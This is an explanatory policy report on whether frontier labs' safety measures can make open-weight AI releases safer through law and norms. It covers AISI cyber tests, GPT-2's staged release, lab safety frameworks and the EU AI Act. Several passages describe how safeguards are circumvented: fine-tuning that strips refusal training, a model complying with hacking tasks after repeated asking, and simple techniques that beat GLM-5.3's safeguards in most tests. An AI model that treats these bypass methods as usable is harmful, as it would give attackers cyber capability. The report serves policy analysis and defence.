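# Can Safety Actions by Leading AI Labs Make Open-Weight Releases Safer Through Policy?

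## Open-weight models and how a lab's actions might reach them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has put its trained parameters online for anyone to download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output, and developers produce them through long and costly training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, copy and change the model without asking the developer. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models are well-known examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer runs or authorises, and users can reach it only through those servers.

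Frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability of the time, voluntarily test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish policies on what they will do if they find any, and occasionally hold a model back. These measures don't directly restrain other companies that want to publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

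Some people hope for spillover, in which a lab's voluntary action indirectly affects open-weight releases by changing the law or what other developers do. Sceptics reply that this influence is weak, comes too late, misses the developers who matter or provokes a backlash. Much of the disagreement is about what publishing weights does and how soon it happens after the closed models are released.

### What publishing the weights changes

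The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to AI models. It runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, paid programming interfaces and downloadable weights, to releases that also include the training code and data. Only the last kind is properly "open source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, don't qualify because they come with licence restrictions and without their training code.

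For safety, the important step on this scale is the one at which the weights become downloadable. Zhang (2026) explained in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before this step, a developer can update its filters, watch for misuse, cut off a user or shut the whole system down. Afterwards, it can do none of these things to downloaded copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who has already saved the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

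Safeguards inside the model are also fragile. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who holds the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Özcan and colleagues noted that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training without noticing when they adapt it to a harmless purpose. Licences offer little help. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

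The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this weakness when its testers asked two Chinese open-weight models to carry out hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This kind of safeguard remains in place when the weights are released. Bengio and colleagues reported that it can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, although the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

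### What openness offers

The case for publishing weights is substantial, and AISI makes part of it. Its own researchers depend on open weights for some safety work. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. A business can build on it without worrying that the provider will alter or retire it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small firms and poorer countries can have a say in the technology only by adapting somebody else's weights. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted to minority languages that a large company might never serve.

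Open models also compete on price. AISI calculated that one long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower prices benefit both companies testing their own networks and criminals.

People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics within a week the way a ransomware crew can.

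Critics have concrete evidence from a later model, GLM-5.3. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and meanwhile an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its comparison deserves some caution. Lee's result comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that sells no rival model.

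### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model is the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Releasing a model with a dangerous ability adds little risk if a search engine or an older model already gives an attacker the same help.

The idea is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to choose what to compare a new model with, and for open weights that choice matters a great deal. A closed model may have the same hacking skill as a new open one, but its developer uses filters and account bans, so attackers can't use that skill as freely. The baseline also changes whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

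Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that each new release raises the yearly risk of some kind of attack by 10% over the previous level. A rule based only on marginal risk would allow every release, but after ten of them the risk would be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1 to the tenth power).

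### How far behind open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. This is how long people have to prepare, whether by fixing software or passing a law. Estimates differ because researchers measure different capabilities and disagree about what counts as matching.

The lag in general ability is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, because a lag measured this way grows daily until the next strong open release.

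Epoch AI used a looser definition of catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not better by a statistically significant margin. The average gap was four months. It rose to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and labs do not always release their best models.

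But general scores can hide large differences in a single dangerous skill, so AISI's work on hacking is more useful here. AISI found that leading open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test.

The lower figure is based on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. A technically minded novice could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require a decade or more of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

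The upper figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's main example has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats this as the weaker evidence because it draws on a smaller set of tests. A model may also stall partway because it can't plan over a long task, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The simulated networks have no active defenders, which a real company might have. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

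The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the federal government, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

AISI cautioned that its figure could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that came in April 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By late September, Fasano and colleagues were describing the open model GLM-5.3 as able, like Mythos Preview, to build complete attacks without human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, slightly below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, and put the lag at six to seven months. Some of those scores rest on only a few tests. The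 evidence suggests that after a lab publicly demonstrates a new hacking capability, something close to it will be available for download in roughly half a year, possibly less.

### Five ways a lab's action could spread

A voluntary decision at one company could influence open-weight releases elsewhere through at least five pathways.

1. Lawmakers copy a lab's thresholds. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear. Zhang describes these as nested if-then commitments. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help with a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards or keep the model back. A statute could impose the same threshold on developers who never volunteered for it.
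2. Others adopt a lab's test methods. For open weights the valuable ones include guardrail-free tests, which evaluate a model without the filters its developer runs on its own servers, and tests in which the evaluators fine-tune the model for harm, as an attacker would.
3. A release decision becomes a precedent. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, it created an example that regulators could cite and that other developers could follow or ignore.
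4. A warning moves governments. A lab that sees a capability early can tell officials or the public what is coming. The post by Fasano and colleagues is a warning of this sort, about somebody else's model.
5. The lab lobbies. It can back a bill, oppose one or offer its own wording. Because labs that sell closed models may gain from rules that burden open ones, this is also the pathway most likely to arouse suspicion.

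### What has to be true for open releases to become safer

A law can adopt a lab's ideas word for word and still not change open-weight releases. For a lab's actions to make those releases safer through policy, four conditions have to hold.

The rule must cover developers of open-weight models, but a government that builds its rules around the labs it already talks to may end up covering only closed models. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models did not yet extend to open ones.

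The policy must also bind developers outside the lab's country, or those developers must adopt it voluntarily. Chinese companies make most of today's leading open-weight models, and an American statute that applied only to American firms would not cover those models, even though their weights can cross borders as easily as any other file.

The third condition is that the rule takes effect before somebody publishes equally capable weights. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability by 17 September. A rule prompted by Mythos Preview would have had to take effect within about five months to cover GLM-5.3, and legislatures seldom act that fast. However, labs may reach a capability well before they release it, as Raschka notes, and a lab that shares what it knows at that stage gives governments more time. Lawmakers can also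 set a threshold before any model has crossed it.

Finally, the safeguard that the rule requires must still work after the model is downloaded. AISI's list of measures that depend on controlling access includes monitoring, banning users and running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). A law could require all of these without affecting a copy on a private machine. Filtering the training data meets this condition. A duty to test before publication also meets it, provided that a bad result can stop the release, because the testing happens while the developer still has the only copy.

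### Telling influence from coincidence

When a law follows a lab's action, four kinds of evidence help to determine whether the action contributed to it.

The simplest check is the order of events, because a cause has to come before its effect. Fasano and colleagues published their warning about GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, twelve days after CAISI's assessment of the same model. If Washington were to restrict such models, Anthropic's post could have added pressure, but it could not have brought GLM-5.3 to the government's notice.

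Matching text is stronger evidence, especially when a law repeats an unusual definition or an exact number from a company's policy. But both documents may have drawn on a common source. Governments and companies agreed on the general form of safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, so a later law may resemble a company's framework because of that agreement. Governments can also influence labs.

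Participants sometimes explain what influenced their decisions. A legislator may name a lab's policy as the model for a bill, or a developer may say it delayed a release because a rival did. Such testimony is valuable but seldom disinterested, because labs like to take credit for good laws and politicians like to show that they have industry support. It is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when people on opposite sides of a dispute give the same account.

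It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the lab's action. Earlier drafts of a law can help if they already contained the provision before the lab acted. So can a comparison with a country where the lab had no presence, or with another company that faced the same pressures and made the same choice unprompted. These comparisons are all imperfect because only a few labs and governments are involved, and they all watch one another. The record will usually support, at most, the judgement that a lab's action made a rule more likely, brought it forward or shaped its wording.

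## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small lab in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it. AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models online with their papers, so this was a deliberate break with custom. It was also the first serious attempt by a leading lab to set a norm for publishing weights.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the possible misuses. OpenAI called its decision to stage the release an experiment. It acknowledged that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that other researchers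 could reproduce the model, but it hoped to give the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI eventually published the whole family of models, from the smallest to the largest.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two larger models to selected partners |
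| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month review and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.)

The phrase "staged release" dates only from May. In February OpenAI had promised no more than to discuss its strategy again in six months.

The fullest account of OpenAI's motives is in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior OpenAI employee recalled that during 2018 colleagues worried they had built "deep fakes for text", and that some people urged the lab not to release the model before the US midterm elections. In January 2019 Google researchers wrote that a related design might generate realistic long articles. OpenAI expected Google to publish without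 any warning and wanted to frame the subject first. The same employee described the decision as partly symbolic, because the field would not be ready for high stakes unless publication norms started to change while the stakes were low.

### What OpenAI and its partners studied

Four university groups examined the larger models under agreements that barred them from sharing the weights. Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. The Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

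OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one Cornell group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. Cornell later compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, but OpenAI had raised the baseline in August by publishing the 774-million model.

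Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. Detection could only partly address this problem, because OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. If a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, for example, it would mislabel 50,000 of a million human-written posts as machine-generated.

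OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

### Who followed and who didn't

Staged release could work only if everyone else able to build a similar model also waited, and a surprising number of them did. Hugging Face, then a small company making conversational AI, announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter carefully. Facebook and Harvard researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model and did not publish it. The chip maker NVIDIA published code for training an 8.3-billion-parameter model but withheld the weights, a decision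 the OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

The best evidence that OpenAI changed anyone else's behaviour comes from one of its critics. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that withholding such models from researchers was the greater danger, and Shevlane had the impression that Zellers would happily have published the largest version. Zellers held it back at first because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". But he published the training code, and he emailed the largest model to researchers who asked, after doing little more than searching the web for their names.

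In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing time from Google that he valued at $43,000. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy head, told him in more detail how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the safety of superintelligent AI, argued to him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers ought to be able to say they need more time without everyone mocking or undercutting them. Leahy immediately decided not to publish the model.

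Leahy's decision to withhold his model probably prevented very little harm. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he reported that it wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, although someone could perhaps have used it to build a better model more quickly.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online. They had adapted Grover's code. On most measures their model was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than anything OpenAI had released. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and said that the pair had no previous experience in language modelling. They argued that since so many others could do the same, publication would help defenders more than attackers.

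OpenAI contributed to this outcome by giving so few researchers access. The Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2, and they built their own models when they could not get what they needed. OpenAI also kept its training data private, so the students assembled a public substitute. By 2023, people were downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

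Google's cloud business gave free computing time to Leahy and to the Brown students. Gokaslan thought Google wanted to show that its chips were the easiest way to train large models. Google asked the Brown students to publish quietly.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over style and subject than GPT-2 did. Two months later OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2. It said publicly that it was continuing with its original plan, but the employee Shevlane interviewed admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

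Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. A malicious actor would have had to wait roughly four to seven months to download something like the full GPT-2. Companies with internal reviews, lawyers and press offices mostly waited. The staged release failed where a couple of students could decide for themselves whether to wait, and it would have failed sooner if the model had been cheaper to replicate.

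### The Partnership on AI and publication norms

OpenAI knew that a norm needed support from others. In March 2019 it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. The guests disagreed about whether corporate labs should check research for malicious uses before publishing it, but one senior figure from a major lab left wanting to see whether the lab's review process should include such a check. In June OpenAI and the Partnership began work on a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves before publication, such as why they might regret the decision a year later.

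Salesforce was an early user of this list of questions, and its experience shows how little the procedure required. Its researchers wrote that they had sought review from experts at the Partnership instead of governing themselves. But Shevlane found that they had spoken only to the Partnership's staff, who did not recommend release and did not think it was their role to make recommendations. Salesforce sent back a summary of its conclusions and kept its answers confidential.

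### A useful precedent or a false alarm

On the favourable reading, the episode created an expectation that labs give reasons for releasing a model. Even Salesforce, which did not follow OpenAI's schedule, felt it had to explain why. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staged release had not been very useful for GPT-2 because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent by showing people another option.

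Several big companies became more cautious. In January 2020 Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model soon afterwards. It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced these decisions. Shevlane could not interview the people responsible, and the claim that Microsoft acted because of the risks of text generation comes from OpenAI. A company may also keep a valuable model private for commercial reasons.

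Critics thought OpenAI had damaged its credibility by withholding a harmless model. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers were largely hostile. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. There was some support for the first claim. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, GPT-2 beat the previous record by only 0.8 points (17.5 against 18.3, where lower is better). OpenAI had also briefed journalists before most scientists could try the model. Any lab that withholds a model risks being accused of seeking attention, because to explain the danger it has to claim that it has built something new, which sounds like boasting.

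Critics worry that if a lab raises an alarm too early, fewer people will listen when a dangerous model does arrive. GPT-2 is a natural example, since nobody observed the feared wave of machine-written disinformation in 2019. But OpenAI had described a possible risk and said openly that it might be wrong, and the press coverage lost much of that nuance. OpenAI's evidence of safety was also not very strong. When it reported no sign of serious misuse in November, the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only 11 weeks, and it was releasing the full model that same day.

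It is also unclear how much trust OpenAI lost, and with whom. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that many machine learning researchers were critical, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky. If OpenAI lost trust mainly among researchers, that still mattered, because the norm depended on their cooperation. Those who doubted OpenAI's warning but followed its example anyway, as AI21 did, might not do so again.

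### No law, and a norm that faded

The episode does not appear to have changed any law. In February 2019 OpenAI urged governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically, and in June it testified in Congress about synthetic media, including text. Its timeline of the following months lists no resulting bill or government programme. AISI and CAISI now do something like the monitoring it asked for, but they came years later, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had given governments a much stronger reason to act. As late as 2021, Shevlane noted, the European Commission's proposed AI rules were aimed at how companies used AI in their services, not how scientists shared their models.

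Staged release lasted somewhat longer among developers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report on large general-purpose models, proposed that independent auditors examine models between stages. It also suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. However, it had already decided in 2020 to keep GPT-3, its next large language model, closed. It did not publish the weights of another major language model until 2025.

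A leak can cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) cited this as a reason to build in protection against leaks. Solaiman, who was lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, also noted that some experts still recommended releasing models in stages.

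In July 2023 Meta made staged release look optional by publishing several sizes of Llama 2 on the same day, including one with 70 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's staged release had failed in 2019 because two students could copy the model, but by 2023 a leading model cost far too much for that, so this weakness was largely gone. A norm of waiting now depended on a few rich companies, though, and at least one of them wanted to publish.

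Opinion had also shifted by 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gathered experts from leading labs, universities and civil society. They described open release as "a positive and enduring feature" of AI while acknowledging its risks, and thought it no longer useful to divide people into camps for and against openness. That leaves room for OpenAI's broader idea that a developer should weigh the risks before publishing weights. But releasing a small model first and waiting to see what happens had not become a general rule, and nothing obliged developers to do it.

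## Company safety frameworks and the European Union's rules

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 depended on a few people's judgement about one model. In September 2023 Anthropic tried to settle how such decisions would be made in advance with a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar policies, and in July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice with a similar structure. The law behind that code applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones.

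### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. The company left later levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards they would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outpaced its safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise covered deployment as well as development.

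OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI scored each model from low to critical on four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" for areas including biology, hacking and AI research.

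Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The timing supports this claim better for OpenAI, which took three months, than for Google DeepMind, which took eight. The idea also had other sources. The evaluation group now called METR had helped develop it, and in October 2023 the British government published guidance recommending "responsible capability scaling" to frontier labs.

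On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind released its safety framework, 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish their own. They included Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, which all release model weights. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise, and Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline.

### How the thresholds entered the EU's code

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce their models' systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act gives little detail about how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Other companies have the same legal duties but must show compliance some other way.

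The safety chapter that experts wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the labs' if-then commitments into a procedure. Each signatory writes a framework that divides every systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The framework describes the safeguards each tier will need and estimates when the signatory's models will reach the next tier. Before releasing a model, the signatory tests it, decides whether the risks are acceptable with a margin for error, and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

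| Document | Where the limit lies | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, tied to dangerous abilities | Pause training or deployment |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Scores from low to critical | No deployment above "medium", no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Critical capability levels | Hold back the model or add precautions |
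| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable" | In the extreme, no development or deployment |
| EU code, July 2025 | Measurable tiers of systemic risk | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |

Every row has the same sequence of capability threshold, matching safeguard and refusal to proceed. The labs specified this sequence before the EU did, and no earlier EU technology law worked quite this way, so the resemblance is good evidence that the labs influenced the EU's rules.

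The code's list of risks has a more mixed origin. It names four that every signatory must examine:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

These closely match OpenAI's four categories from 2023. But some of the code's wording, such as "lowering the barriers to entry" for weapons and "automated vulnerability discovery", resembles President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which predates OpenAI's framework. The AI Act's preamble also mentions lower barriers to entry. The drafters say they took international approaches into account, so governments and labs probably both contributed to the list.

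GovAI, a research centre, goes further and calls company frameworks a foundation for the AI Act itself. Markus Anderljung, a senior GovAI staff member, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the safety chapter, so GovAI had inside knowledge but also a stake in the result. But EU negotiators agreed on the Act's main terms in early December 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks, so the EU would very likely have imposed some duty to manage systemic risk without the labs. The labs probably shaped how companies must carry out that duty.

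### How the Act treats open weights

The Act regulates general-purpose models. The Commission usually considers a model general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

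Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Under the European Commission's conditions for this exemption, people must be free to use, change and share the model, and the developer must publish its weights and basic information about its design. Meta's Llama licences are too restrictive to qualify. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made clear that the copyright duties apply to all developers.

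A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if it is open-source. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, but a developer above that threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that a model can also qualify on other criteria. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold.

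Two well-known open-weight models fall on opposite sides of the EU's training-compute threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data.

- DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. This comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The later training that turned it into R1 added comparatively little. DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, so the exemption would apply.
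- Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Meta would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights until it published them.

Because both models came out before August 2025, their developers have until August 2027 to comply. The compute threshold also has a weakness, because a developer that trains efficiently can publish a more capable model with fewer duties. R1 was better than Llama 3.1 405B at mathematics and programming, although DeepSeek used less than a tenth of the compute.

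For models above the threshold, several of the code's measures would still protect people after the weights are downloaded. Safeguards must suit the way a company releases its model and withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. A model whose only safeguard was training to refuse dangerous requests would probably fail this requirement if its weights were public. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and initially withholding the weights, a step close to what OpenAI did with GPT-2. Signatories must also let outside evaluators test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Özcan and colleagues observed that, for open-weight models, the code concentrates on work before release.

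The rules have less effect on people who modify a published model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this as non-binding but a good indication of how regulators will act. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

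### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* at the start of August 2026. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with developers better known for open weights, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

Mistral is the most likely case of the code affecting open releases. Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the company had published only a framework for moderating what users type, which included no testing for dangerous capabilities. By signing the code, Mistral accepted a fuller procedure for any model that poses systemic risk.

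Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reported. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had already made less demanding voluntary commitments by signing the Seoul commitments and publishing its own framework in February 2025. But when it released the Llama 4 models that spring, Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of them against that framework.

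xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were excessive. It must show the Commission by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the list. Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed by August 2026. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argued that signing might help these developers sell in Europe but could bring trouble at home over sending advanced weights abroad. If they don't sign, it argued, they face higher compliance costs and have less say in the rules.

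### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes and restrict access to the European market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

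On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the regulator and had found it very cooperative until then. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to help with testing.

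The Commission made its strongest public threat in September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. A recall would not remove open weights that people had already downloaded, although the Commission could press hosting sites and European businesses to stop offering the model.

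There is no public sign that the Commission has held a Chinese open-weight developer to the systemic-risk duties. Mätzler does not say who received the August requests, so DeepSeek or Alibaba may have been among them. No fine or recall is publicly known for any company.

The law covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and posting weights on a public site for download can count as offering them. Applying it is harder, because the Commission has to know how much compute a company used or show that its model is dangerous for some other reason, and a company with little business in Europe has less reason to cooperate.

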